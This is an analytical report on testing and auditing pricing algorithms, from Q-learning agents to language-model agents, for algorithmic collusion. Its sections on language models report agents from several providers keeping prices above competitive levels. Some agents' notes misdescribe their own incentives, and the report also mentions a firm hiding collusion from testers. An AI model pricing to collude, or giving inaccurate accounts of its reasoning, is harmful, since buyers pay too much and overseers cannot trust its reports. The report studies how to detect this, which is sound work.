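Carissimo and colleagues let sellers choose the settings of untrained Q-learning programs. The products are identical, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market, which buys 6 − p units at a price of p. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 6, and each program remembers only its rival's last price. Each seller chooses a learning rate, a discount factor and a fixed probability of charging a random price, with ten possible values for each.

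That makes 1,000 settings per seller and a million pairs. Carissimo and colleagues ran each pair 40 times, with 40,000 rounds per run, and each run took about ten seconds. The experiment would have taken 4,630 days on one processor, but it took a week in parallel. A seller's payoff is its average profit over the whole run, so mistakes made while learning lower it.

They found only one equilibrium, in which both sellers choose an algorithm with a learning rate of 0.12 and a discount factor of 0.22 that sets a random price 28 per cent of the time. Prices fluctuate, and profits are only slightly above the competitive level.

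The pairs of settings on the Pareto frontier, where neither seller could earn more without the other earning less, are all asymmetric. The program that earns more learns slowly, experiments little and gives most weight to immediate profit, while its rival learns fast, experiments often and gives future profit a high weight. None of these pairs is an equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues argue that designers could reach them only by coordinating their settings. They call this algorithm orchestration and regard it as explicit collusion.

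They extend the argument to the steady high prices that Calvano and colleagues found. The agents in that experiment gradually stopped choosing prices at random, but the grid that Carissimo and colleagues searched contains only fixed rates of random pricing. They showed that a rate of zero is not an equilibrium choice, but the claim about rates that fall over time is an extrapolation. Adding a few schedules with falling rates to the grid would test it.

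Carissimo and colleagues also propose a test that uses only observed prices. An authority first simulates the prices that the equilibrium settings would produce. It then checks whether the real prices are noisy, whether both sellers' prices follow similar distributions, and whether the average is near the bottom of the range. The authority rejects the hypothesis that the sellers chose their settings competitively unless all three conditions hold. To compare the distributions, the researchers suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

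The test would reject far too often. Two sellers who steadily charge the competitive price would fail because their prices contain no noise. The agents in Luo and colleagues' pure equilibrium would fail because their prices are too high, even though neither seller could gain by switching to any of the nine other options. A rejection shows only that the prices do not match one equilibrium of one simulated meta-game. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also assumes independent observations, but a pricing program's choices usually depend on the previous round.

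### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in how they model demand and in what the programs remember, but the most important difference is probably the strategies the programs start with. In Carissimo and colleagues' study, every round of learning counts toward a seller's payoff, and no program can begin with a strategy that already rewards high prices and punishes low ones. Luo and colleagues' sellers can use such strategies without having to learn them first, so their meta-game leaves out the stage at which collusion was hardest to reach.

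Carissimo and colleagues object to free training because it prepares agents for opponents they will not face. Luo and colleagues partly answer this by pairing agents from different training sessions. In the pure equilibrium, the index falls from more than 0.8 for agents trained together to about 0.7 for agents from different sessions, so prior coordination helps but is not essential. A firm could also train both sides of a market in its own simulator without contacting its rival.

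The period over which sellers count their profits also matters within each study. Luo and colleagues' index falls from 0.35 to 0.20 when the run lasts 3,000 rounds instead of 10,000. When Carissimo and colleagues judged programs by their final strategies instead of their average profits, the equilibrium discount factor rose from 0.22 to 0.99, and the rate of random pricing rose to 44 per cent because losses from experimenting no longer counted.

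High prices can be an equilibrium choice even if every available algorithm ends up at the competitive price. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) proved this for two sellers who each charge either a high or a low price. Each seller's program gradually shifts towards whichever price raises its current profit, and the seller chooses only how fast the program learns. Since the low price is always more profitable in a single round, both programs eventually reach it at any learning speed.

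A fast-learning program gains by undercutting early, but it may also push its rival to cut prices sooner. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that an equilibrium in learning speeds exists only if a price cut gains more against a low-priced rival than against a high-priced one. This condition holds in the two-price duopoly from the start of the report, where cutting the price gains 10.50 against a rival at 1.473 and only 3.05 against a rival at 1.925. If the profits also meet a further condition, both sellers choose slow learners, and buyers pay high prices during the transition to competitive pricing. A tester who examined only the final strategies would find competitive pricing and no profitable deviation.

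### How precise the equilibria are

Luo and colleagues rank the options by NE-regret, a measure that Jordan and colleagues introduced for trading competitions. For a meta-strategy m and an equilibrium mixture σ*,

NE-regret(m) = u(σ*, σ*) − u(m, σ*).

The NE-regret of an option m is how much less a seller earns by using m than by playing the equilibrium mixture, when its rival plays that mixture. It is zero for every option the equilibrium uses and cannot be negative for the others, or the mixture would not be an equilibrium. With both costs at 1, the worst option is a less colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.005, which has an NE-regret of 1.28. The best option the equilibrium does not use is a less colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5, which has an NE-regret of 0.11.

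Luo and colleagues give each NE-regret a 95 per cent confidence interval, which in this game is between ±0.04 and ±0.07, so even the regret of 0.11 is distinguishable from zero. A PAC guarantee would be stronger, because it would cover all the profits in the table at once and would hold even if the runs were as noisy as the range of possible profits allows.

On the permitted prices, a seller's profit in one round lies between about 10.6 and 41.2, a range of roughly 30. There are 100 profits to estimate. If the 4,000 runs of each pairing were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give an error of

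30 · √( ln(2 · 100 / 0.05) / (2 · 4,000) ) ≈ 0.97

on each profit, and twice that, about 1.9, on each regret. This is larger than every NE-regret in the equal-cost Q-learning games. To reduce the error on regret to 0.1, Luo and colleagues would have needed about 1.5 million runs per pairing.

A certificate with a tolerance of 1.9 would be almost useless for detecting collusion. Suppose two sellers always charge 1.62, whatever their rival does. Each earns about 28, the same as in the pure equilibrium, and could gain only about 0.7 a round by undercutting. They would pass easily, although their prices stay high only because neither seller ever changes its price.

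Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary here. An interval of ±0.05 from 4,000 independent runs implies a standard deviation of about 1.6, and with that value Bennett's inequality reduces the error bound on regret to about 0.25. That would be enough to confirm that the worst options are worse, but not to rule out the best unused one.

The harder problem is that the runs are not independent. Each set of 100 runs uses the same policies and changes only the starting prices. If the result is to describe a whole category of policies, there are only 40 independent draws. The Hoeffding error on regret is then ten times larger, about 19, which exceeds the gap of 11.45 between competitive and monopoly profit.

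The published intervals probably treat all 4,000 runs as independent, because getting ±0.05 from 40 draws would require the regret to have a standard deviation between draws of only 0.16, which seems too small for policies that differ so much. If so, the intervals show how precisely the experiment measured those particular policies, averaged over starting prices, but they do not cover the variation from drawing a new set of policies. Drawing new policies for every run would have reduced this uncertainty without more simulation.

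Carissimo and colleagues ran each pair only 40 times, so with a million pairs the Hoeffding error on regret is over 90 per cent of the profit range. Certifying only the equilibrium they report would be much easier. It is symmetric, so a tester needs to simulate only the equilibrium itself and one seller's 999 alternatives. Reducing the error on regret to 5 per cent of the profit range would take about 8,500 runs of each of these 1,000 pairs, or 8.5 million runs in total. At ten seconds per run, that is about 980 days of computing, roughly a fifth of what the original experiment used.

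### Algorithms missing from the list

More runs would not help with algorithms that nobody simulated. In EGTA, players in a restricted game may use only the strategies on the analyst's list. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) notes that this list is typically a small fraction of all the strategies available. A certificate for the restricted game guarantees only that no seller can gain much by switching to another algorithm on the list.

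Luo and colleagues' robustness check shows how much the list of policies can matter. They compared colluding and robustly colluding policies at five learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7. In the main experiment, the pure equilibrium was to choose a colluding policy with a rate of 0.5. In the check, that choice had an NE-regret of 0.33 and was no longer an equilibrium. Sellers used only robustly colluding policies, with an index of about 0.4. Either a policy with one of the new learning rates beats the old choice, or a different sample of policies changed the averages. Luo and colleagues take the similar level of collusion as a sign that the result is robust. That is fair for prices, but a small change to the list changed which policies sellers chose in equilibrium.

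Grouping policies into categories also leaves out some deviations. A seller in the meta-game receives a random policy from its chosen category, while a real firm would test its policies and deploy the best one. Luo and colleagues also calculated exact best replies when sorting the policies, but did not let sellers choose them. Colluding policies are by definition easy for a best reply to exploit. A policy that learns quickly may eventually protect itself, but the experiment does not show how much an exploiter would earn before then.

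Choosing which strategies to add is called strategy exploration. For strategy lists too long to simulate in full, Wellman and colleagues describe a method called minimum-regret-first search. For each profile, the analyst records the largest gain from any deviation simulated so far, then simulates one more deviation from the profile where that gain is smallest. The search usually confirms a low-regret profile after covering only a small part of the payoff table.

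Some searches simulate fewer profiles, but their guarantees are weak. Wellman and colleagues give one that always finds an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with ten strategies per player after simulating 19 profiles. Its tolerance is half the payoff range, which in the duopoly is about 15. At that tolerance, any pair of prices between the competitive and monopoly levels could count as an approximate equilibrium.

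Neither method can find a strategy that is missing from the list. For that, researchers train a new program to beat the existing ones. The best-known version is Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey in *Policy Space Response Oracles*. Applied to the meta-game, it would work as follows:

1. Simulate the current algorithms against each other and find an equilibrium of the resulting table.
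2. Have one seller play its part of that equilibrium, and train a new algorithm to earn as much as possible against it.
3. Add the new algorithm to the list, simulate it against the others, and repeat until training no longer finds a worthwhile gain.

In a game with finitely many strategies, this process eventually reaches a true equilibrium if each search has some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists. In the worst case, it has to add every strategy first. Training against the equilibrium can also be too narrow, because the new algorithm gets no practice against rivals that the equilibrium leaves out. Many versions of PSRO therefore mix other strategies into the training.

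Learned replies are necessary because the exact method, dynamic programming, works only against a rival whose strategy is fixed. In that case it needed 225 states. If the rival is still learning, the state must also include its table of 3,375 estimates, because each estimate can change during the run and affect the rival's later prices. There are then far too many possible states for a computer to go through one by one.

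A learner's failure to find a profitable reply proves little. If a trained program gains 2 over the equilibrium strategy, regret is at least 2, apart from sampling error. If it gains nothing, the known lower bound on regret stays at zero, where it was before the search. A stronger learner, a longer training run or a different starting point might still find a profitable reply. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for a profile that survives such a search, meaning only that the available computing power was not enough to find a profitable reply.

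A weak search can be badly misleading, as the one-round price cuts were in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment. A tester could use such cases to check a learner before relying on it. A computer can calculate the exact best reply to frozen agents, so the tester can see how much of the available gain the learner finds. A learner that finds nearly all of it may still miss something against a rival that adapts, but a tester should not use one that finds only half to clear a pricing agent.

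## Language-model pricing agents and the cost of each run

A computer can calculate the exact best reply to a frozen Q-learning agent because the agent's whole strategy fits in a table. A language model has no such table. It takes a page of text as input and returns a price, which can vary even when the text is the same. To find out what price it would set, a tester has to call the model once for every seller in every round, and each call takes time and costs money.

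### GPT-4 in the standard duopoly

Fish and colleagues began putting pairs of GPT-4 agents into the standard duopoly in December 2023. In each round, an agent receives a prompt with its goal, its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 rounds of past prices with its own sales and profits. It never sees the demand formula. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent also writes down plans and insights, which reappear in its next prompt. When GPT-4 ran a monopoly, all 12 runs with these notes settled at the monopoly price, but only 6 of 12 did so when the experimenters erased the notes after each round.

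The duopoly experiment compared two prompts, P1 and P2, both of which made long-run profit the agent's top priority. P1 also told the agent not to undermine profitability. P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation, or revealed that the competitor was also a program. Each prompt had 21 runs of 300 rounds, and the results cover the last 50 rounds of each run.

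Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With P2, prices averaged 1.689 and each seller earned 28.6, for a Collusion Index of 0.55. P1 led to substantially higher prices, some above the monopoly price of 1.925, and to profits close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below the competitor would increase sales, agents with either prompt said yes in 20 out of 20 samples, so the difference between the prompts did not come from what the agents knew about undercutting.

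A third prompt changed P2 to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, less patient sellers find it harder to collude. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues also repeated the P1 experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Prices averaged 1.79 and profits 27.2, an index of 0.43.

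### Fear of price wars

The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which only 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and asked for a new price. The price rose by 0.039 on average in 3,024 trials. It fell by 0.038 on average in 4,032 trials that used sentences recommending undercutting instead. Erasing the insights may also have affected prices, but they were erased in both experiments, so the difference of nearly 0.08 between the two results must come from the sentences.

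This is good evidence that the agents avoid price cuts partly because of what they write about price wars, but it doesn't show whether the rival would actually start one. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With P1, an agent carried over 0.484 of its own last price change and followed 0.103 of its rival's. With P2, it followed only 0.022 of its rival's.

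If one of two P1 sellers permanently cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66, these estimates imply that its rival would eventually lower its own by 0.265 × 0.103 / (1 − 0.484), or about 0.05. The first seller would then earn about 39 a round instead of 33.75, so such a weak response would not deter the cut. However, the estimates describe ordinary play, and an agent might react more strongly to a large, sudden cut.

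*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) directly tests whether pricing agents punish a rival's price cut. The experimenters clone the market and both agents in the middle of a run. In the clone, one seller either charges the price that maximises its profit for that round or cuts its own price by 10 per cent, and both copies then continue for six rounds. A response counts as punishment only if it is statistically significant and the deviation is unprofitable. The experimenters calculate that a rival concerned only with current profit would cut its price by 0.29 to 0.43 for each 1.00 of the original cut. The GPT-4 agents' ordinary response of 0.103 and long-run total of about 0.20 are both smaller.

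### When sellers differ

Real competitors are unlikely to use the same model with the same prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several differences between agents, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set an agent's patience by writing a discount factor of either 0.95 or 0 into its prompt. They ran each condition ten times, ending a run when all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

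| Sellers | Average price | Published increase over competition | Increase over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.801 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one with discount factor 0 | 1.619 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, one without its rival's past prices | 1.576 | 7% | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.775 | 21% | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.000 | 36% | 46% |
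| Four patient | 1.632 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.514 | 3% | 15% |

Two agents with a discount factor of 0 charged 1.472, almost exactly the competitive price. Differences in patience or information reduced prices considerably, but a difference in model size did not.

The published figures for larger markets are too low because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the duopoly's competitive price of 1.47. The demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, and the last column uses these instead. Five sellers never met the stopping rule, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed to emerge. Yet even the lowest price in the final round was, on average, 15 per cent above the competitive level. The three sellers' price of 2.00 equals their joint monopoly price, but it is also a round number that a model might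 choose without calculating.

A smaller check with GPT-5-mini gave more extreme results. Two patient agents charged 2.31 and earned about 24 each, barely more than under competition. Either could have earned about 51 in one round by cutting its price to 1.76. When the prompt told the agents to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04 and earned about 2 each, although either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price. Both pairs fail a one-round equilibrium test, but buyers pay far too much with the first pair and almost nothing above cost with the second. A firm would have little reason to adopt the anti-collusion prompt voluntarily.

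*Who Leads and Who Collects* reports 20 runs of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations of the cheapest models from four providers, with four sellers in each market. When all four sellers used the same model, the Collusion Index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT, whose prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models does not reliably lower prices, since two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, although a market with one seller using each model reached only 0.02.

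The high prices seem to come more from habit than from agents punishing rivals that undercut them. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50, and most of the price changes came in the first 30 rounds. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek agents charged about six cents less and earned more, and the Gemini agents mostly did not retaliate.

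In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at 3.00, even though a seller that cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned nearly 16 times as much in that round. The agents mistakenly described this outcome in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave, so an agent's account of its own incentives still needs to be tested.

The software around a model also affects the prices it sets. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran the same Gemini model in different setups. An agent modelled on those of Fish and colleagues, which sees the full price history and sets a price every round, charged roughly the monopoly price in the standard duopoly. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the history with a summary cut the price increase roughly in half. When the agent had both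 restrictions and chose only a probability distribution over prices every 50 rounds, 87 per cent of the increase disappeared. These comparisons rest on five runs each, and individual runs varied widely, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size.

### What a deviation means for a prompted agent

A seller that uses a language model can depart from its current strategy in several ways, and a test can cover some of them better than others.

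| Change by one seller | What the firm needs | What a test can cover |
|---|---|---|
| A forced price for one round | A manual override | Every price on a grid, in the situations that the runs reach |
| Another prompt | Someone to rewrite the text | A chosen list of prompts |
| Another model or setup | A new supplier or different software | Models on sale at the time, in a few setups |
| A trained best reply | A simulator and a good imitation of the rival | Whatever the training finds |

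Forced prices are the easiest to test, but testing only a one-round price cut can miss more profitable plans, as it did with Q-learning agents. With a language-model agent, the tester cannot make up for this by checking every situation, because there are too many. If the agent reads 100 rounds of history and each seller has 15 possible prices, the number of possible situations has 236 digits, even before counting the agent's notes.

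Rewriting the prompt is probably the cheapest lasting change a firm can make, but no test can include every prompt. Luo and colleagues' game between GPT-5 mini prompts, for instance, included six. In a further 21 runs, Fish and colleagues matched a P1 agent with a P2 agent, and the P2 agent charged less and earned more than its rival. A P1 seller's regret, however, depends on what it would earn with P2 against P1, minus what it already earns with P1 against P1, which is close to the monopoly profit. The P2 agent's lead over its rival therefore does not prove that a P1 seller would gain by switching. Switching would also lower the rival's price, because P1 agents charge less against P2 than against each other.

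A similar problem arises when sellers can change models. To check whether an all-Claude market is in equilibrium, the tester has to replace one of the four sellers with each of the other models in turn. None of the 11 combinations in *Who Leads and Who Collects* has three sellers using one model and the fourth using another, so its 220 runs cannot establish whether any of the markets is in equilibrium. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) treats the choice of model as a meta-game and subtracts the cost of running the model from the payoff, so switching to a more expensive model is profitable only if its extra earnings exceed its extra cost.

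The most demanding deviation to test is a program trained to beat the rival. Bichler and colleagues describe an ε-equilibrium test that would cover such deviations from every relevant state that play keeps returning to, but they leave the test to later work. The tester would have to train the program against the rival, which needs one model call per round. Frick's soft actor-critic agents trained for 50,000 rounds, so training them this way would take 50,000 calls, and possibly more if the rival were less predictable than their original opponents. The profile would fail if the trained program earned clearly more in fresh runs than the agent it replaced.

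Passing a profile takes much more computing than failing it. Repeatedly training new strategies and adding them to the game takes even more, because each addition creates many new profiles. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies simulation as the main use of computing in this approach. In its four-player example, extending each player's list from nine strategies to ten takes 3.4 million runs, at 1,000 runs per profile. With four language-model sellers and 300 rounds per run, that is about 4.1 billion model calls.

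### How many model calls a certificate needs

Experiments with language models typically have about 20 runs per condition. Suppose a tester checks one profile of a duopoly with ten strategies per seller, which requires 19 profiles and 20 profit estimates. With 20 runs per profile and 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's formula gives an error of

c · √( ln(2 · 20 / 0.05) / (2 · 20) ) ≈ 0.41c,

or 41 per cent of the profit range c. The error on regret is twice as large. If a seller's average profit can vary by 30, as in the earlier examples, regret is uncertain by about 25, which is more than twice the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. A study of this size may reveal large differences in price, but it certifies nothing useful about equilibrium.

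Each run of 300 rounds with two agents takes 600 calls, so the total rises quickly as the tester demands more precision.

| Error on each profit (share of range) | Runs per profile | Model calls for 19 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 20 | 228,000 |
| 10% | 335 | 3.8 million |
| 5% | 1,340 | 15 million |
| 1% | 33,400 | 381 million |

For comparison, the whole experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* took 176,000 calls.

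The test needs less precision when undercutting is more profitable. At the monopoly price, undercutting a rival that never reacts gains 7.42 a round, and about 10 million calls would guarantee that the test detects this gain. At a price of 1.69, about the average with P2, the gain is only 1.57, and detecting it would take about 220 million calls. An error close to 1 per cent is therefore a reasonable requirement for moderately high prices.

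Keppo and colleagues needed about 48 hours for a 1,000-round run with two agents. At that speed, 635,000 runs of 300 rounds would take about 1,000 years on the same equipment, although a tester could spread them over many machines. Paying a model provider might be more practical. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The output from the 381 million calls in those runs would cost about $11,000 for the cheapest model, GPT-5 nano, and $213,000 for Claude Haiku 4.5, at the list prices and answer lengths in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. The prompts would cost extra.

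A competition authority could afford this for one important case. But those agents answered in about 100 tokens, with their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. An agent that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each price would cost about 50 times as much. The calculation also covers only one pair of agents in one simulated market.

### Ways to use fewer calls

If both sellers use the same agent, the tester can reduce the number of calls without losing rigour. A deviation by one seller is then equivalent to the same deviation by the other, so the tester needs only ten profiles instead of 19, and the number of calls falls from 381 million to about 180 million. Without this shortcut, cutting the list from ten strategies to three reduces the number of calls to about 82 million, but the certificate then covers only two alternatives for each seller.

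Shorter runs can also reduce the cost. In a pilot for *Who Leads and Who Collects*, results from rounds 151 to 200 were almost the same as those from rounds 251 to 300, so the last 100 rounds added little. However, rounds within a run should not be counted as separate observations. A market that settles at a high price usually stays there, so between 75 and 99 per cent of the variation in the Collusion Index was between runs, and 200 rounds of one run provide little more information than a single observation.

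If the standard deviation of profit across runs is known to be a tenth of the profit range, Bennett's inequality reduces the runs needed per profile from 33,400 to about 1,760, and the total number of calls to 20 million. The reduction is smaller for models whose results vary more between runs. The variance of the index between runs was 0.036 in all-Claude markets and 0.416 in all-GPT markets, so GPT would need almost 12 times as many runs for the same precision.

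A tester who estimates the variance still needs the larger allowance described earlier, because a few runs can miss rare behaviour. If a market freezes at an extreme price in one run out of 20 on average, a tester who makes 20 runs has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it.

Shared random seeds reduce the noise in a comparison. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so two copies of an agent with the same prompt and seed should give the same answer. If the tester runs one copy with a deviation and one without, much of the luck affects both and cancels out. When each profit has variance σ² and the correlation between the two is ρ, the variance of their difference is

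2σ²(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.9, the tester needs about a tenth as many runs as with independent runs, if the bound accounts for variance. The correlation weakens as the two copies' histories diverge, because the same seed can produce a different answer to a different prompt. Some providers also don't guarantee identical answers for the same seed.

Cloning a run just before the deviation also saves calls. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, the six rounds after the cloning take 24 calls for two agents in two copies, compared with 1,200 for two complete runs. But at a discount factor of 0.95, six rounds account for only 26 per cent of the value of a constant stream of future profits. A price cut that raises profit over six rounds may still lose money overall if the rival's response lasts longer.

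Replacing the model with a cheaper one is riskier. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, could not afford to repeat the GPT-4 experiments and used DeepSeek-V3.1, for about $100 in total. P1 again produced higher prices than P2, but both prompts produced lower prices than they had with GPT-4. The average price with P2 was below the competitive level, whereas with GPT-4 it was 1.689. A tester who relied on DeepSeek-V3.1 would therefore have cleared P2, even though it leads to supracompetitive prices with GPT-4. This is a form of simulator bias, which more runs would not reduce.

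Bichler and colleagues replaced one of their agents with a short formula that favours recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones. The formula's final price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, a smaller gap than with any alternative they tried. But prices in that market move in steps of 0.013 and the cheaper seller gets all the sales, so even a small error can change which seller earns the profit.

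Substitutes are still useful for finding promising deviations. The tester can try thousands of prompts or pricing rules against the cheap substitute, then run the best few against the real agent. The substitute's errors would not affect the final measurements, just as prediction errors do not in Lanier and colleagues' method.

Testers can legitimately call the model less often only if the firm does so too. One of Bichler and colleagues' agents chooses a new distribution of prices every 25 rounds, so a run of 2,000 rounds takes 80 calls instead of 2,000. Because the setup affects the price, results from this agent are weak evidence about one that uses the same model to choose a price every round.

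### How long a result stays valid

A certificate applies to a strategy profile, which for language-model sellers includes each seller's model, prompt, memory and settings. Changing any of these creates a new profile. Fish and colleagues found supracompetitive prices with both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so this general tendency can persist through two years of model development. That isn't enough to extend a certificate to a new profile, because a small change in price or in the response to undercutting can make an unprofitable deviation profitable.

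A firm may not know that its agent has changed, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ten runs with two Gemini and two GPT sellers gave an average index of 0.05 on 16 September 2026, and ten more with the same settings gave 0.65 the next day. One such difference among 11 comparisons could be chance, but the experiment cannot rule out an overnight update. Downloaded models, such as the one Keppo and colleagues used, avoid this problem because the tester can keep an exact copy.

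Prompt changes are harder to control because firms can make them at any time, and their effects vary between models. Instructing GPT-5-mini not to collude lowered its prices almost to cost. Garra found that a prompt warning reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's above-competitive pricing but did not eliminate it. Testers therefore cannot assume that an instruction that worked with one model will work with its successor.

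Competitors' changes matter too, since each seller's regret depends on what the others do. If four sellers each change their model or prompt twice a year, the market has a new profile every six or seven weeks on average. When one seller in a duopoly adopts a new prompt, the tester can reuse the earlier runs of that seller's other options against the unchanged rival, but has to measure the rival's options against the new prompt. With ten strategies each, that means running about half of the profiles again.

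Testers need a record of these changes to know when a new test is due. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging the model version, the prompt, the market data the agent saw, its memory, how it sampled its answer, the price it recommended and any human override. These records at least let a tester check whether the agent now setting prices is the one that passed.

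## Auditing a seller's own records instead of a simulator

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that uses a seller's own records instead of a simulator. The auditor takes the prices one seller charged in its actual market and works out whether the seller could have earned more by systematically replacing each price with another. Hartline and his co-authors object to simulated tests because a pricing agent has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, and the ones it meets in the market may not be among those tested. A firm could even hide collusion from the tester, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests.

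### Two measures of regret from a price log

External regret, also called best-in-hindsight regret, compares a seller's average profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Calibrated regret, or swap regret, lets the replacement depend on the price charged, so that every 1.925 might become 1.699 while every 1.473 stays as it is. If pₜ is the price charged in round t and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, then over T rounds

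external regret = max over p of (1/T) · Σₜ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)],

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) · Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price. Both measures leave the rival's prices as they were.

The log below covers 100 rounds of the three-price duopoly. The last three columns show what the seller would have earned at each price, given the rival's actual price.

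| Rounds | Seller's price | Rival's price | Profit earned | At 1.473 | At 1.699 | At 1.925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.75 | 36.80 | 41.00 | 33.75 |
| 25 | 1.699 | 1.925 | 41.00 | 36.80 | 41.00 | 33.75 |
| 50 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.30 | 22.30 | 18.54 | 11.80 |
| Average | | | 29.84 | 29.55 | 29.77 | 22.78 |

The seller earned an average of 29.84 per round. The best fixed price, 1.699, would have averaged 29.77, so external regret is −0.07. But in the 25 rounds when the seller charged 1.925, it would have earned an average of 7.25 more per round by charging 1.699. Those rounds are a quarter of the total, so calibrated regret is 1.81. External regret doesn't reflect this gain because charging 1.699 in every round would have earned less than the seller did whenever the rival's price was low.

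Hartline and colleagues give an example in which a seller uses private information to collude. Buyers value each of two products at anything from 0 to 1, and the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer this way. It could earn at most about 0.177 by charging everyone the same price, so its external regret is negative. It would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

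### Why low calibrated regret counts as non-collusion

Hartline and colleagues call a seller non-collusive if its calibrated regret tends to zero as the rounds accumulate. They reason that a colluding seller keeps its price above its best response to its rivals' prices, so a seller that responds as well as it can to its market is not colluding. A seller can meet this condition whatever its rivals do.

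The condition also allows prices to move together for innocent reasons. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week. If each charges the best price for weekday demand, none has any regret, although their prices rise and fall together.

If every seller meets the condition, the record of their prices approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, a pattern in which no seller, knowing its own price, would expect to gain by charging a different one. In the duopoly models studied so far, average prices then converge to the competitive level. Vanishing external regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes, and some of these equilibria have high prices.

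Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the weaker condition fails even when nobody has private information. They construct a market in which one seller uses a mean-based learner, a common type of program that rarely charges a price whose past profits are clearly lower than another price's. The seller's rival can steer this program into charging high prices in a constant share of rounds. Both sellers then earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, even though the external regret of both vanishes.

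Learning programs with vanishing calibrated regret have been available since the 2000s, so Hartline and his co-authors see little hardship in requiring them. Software that merely optimises badly would also fail the audit, which they accept because, they argue, a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use it. Their standard is therefore broader than collusion in the strict sense, which requires punishment.

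### Estimating sales at other prices

A log shows what a seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. The 2024 audit fills the gap with the propensity score, a standard statistical method. In each round, the agent has to record the price, the quantity sold and the probabilities with which it chose among its prices. The auditor then estimates the sales at each price p as

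actual sales / probability of p, if the seller charged p in that round, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a seller charges 1.699 with probability 0.1 while its rival charges 1.925. Each time it does, it sells 58.7 units, and the auditor divides this by 0.1 and records 587. The auditor records zero in the other 90% of rounds, so the average is the correct 58.7.

Auditing a seller's own records works only if every price has some chance of being charged in every round. An existing agent can meet this requirement by occasionally picking a price at random. If there are 15 prices and each needs a probability of at least 1 per cent, the agent has to pick at random in 15 per cent of its rounds.

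The 2025 version drops this requirement because a seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices. For example, a shop might charge 2.99 but never 3.00. Since sales do not rise when the price goes up, a seller would sell at most as much at an unused price as at the next lower price it does use. The auditor assumes it would sell exactly that much. If the seller uses no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would buy. The regret calculated this way is called pessimistic regret, and it is the highest calibrated regret consistent with the record. For the shop, the assumption adds at most one cent of regret per sale.

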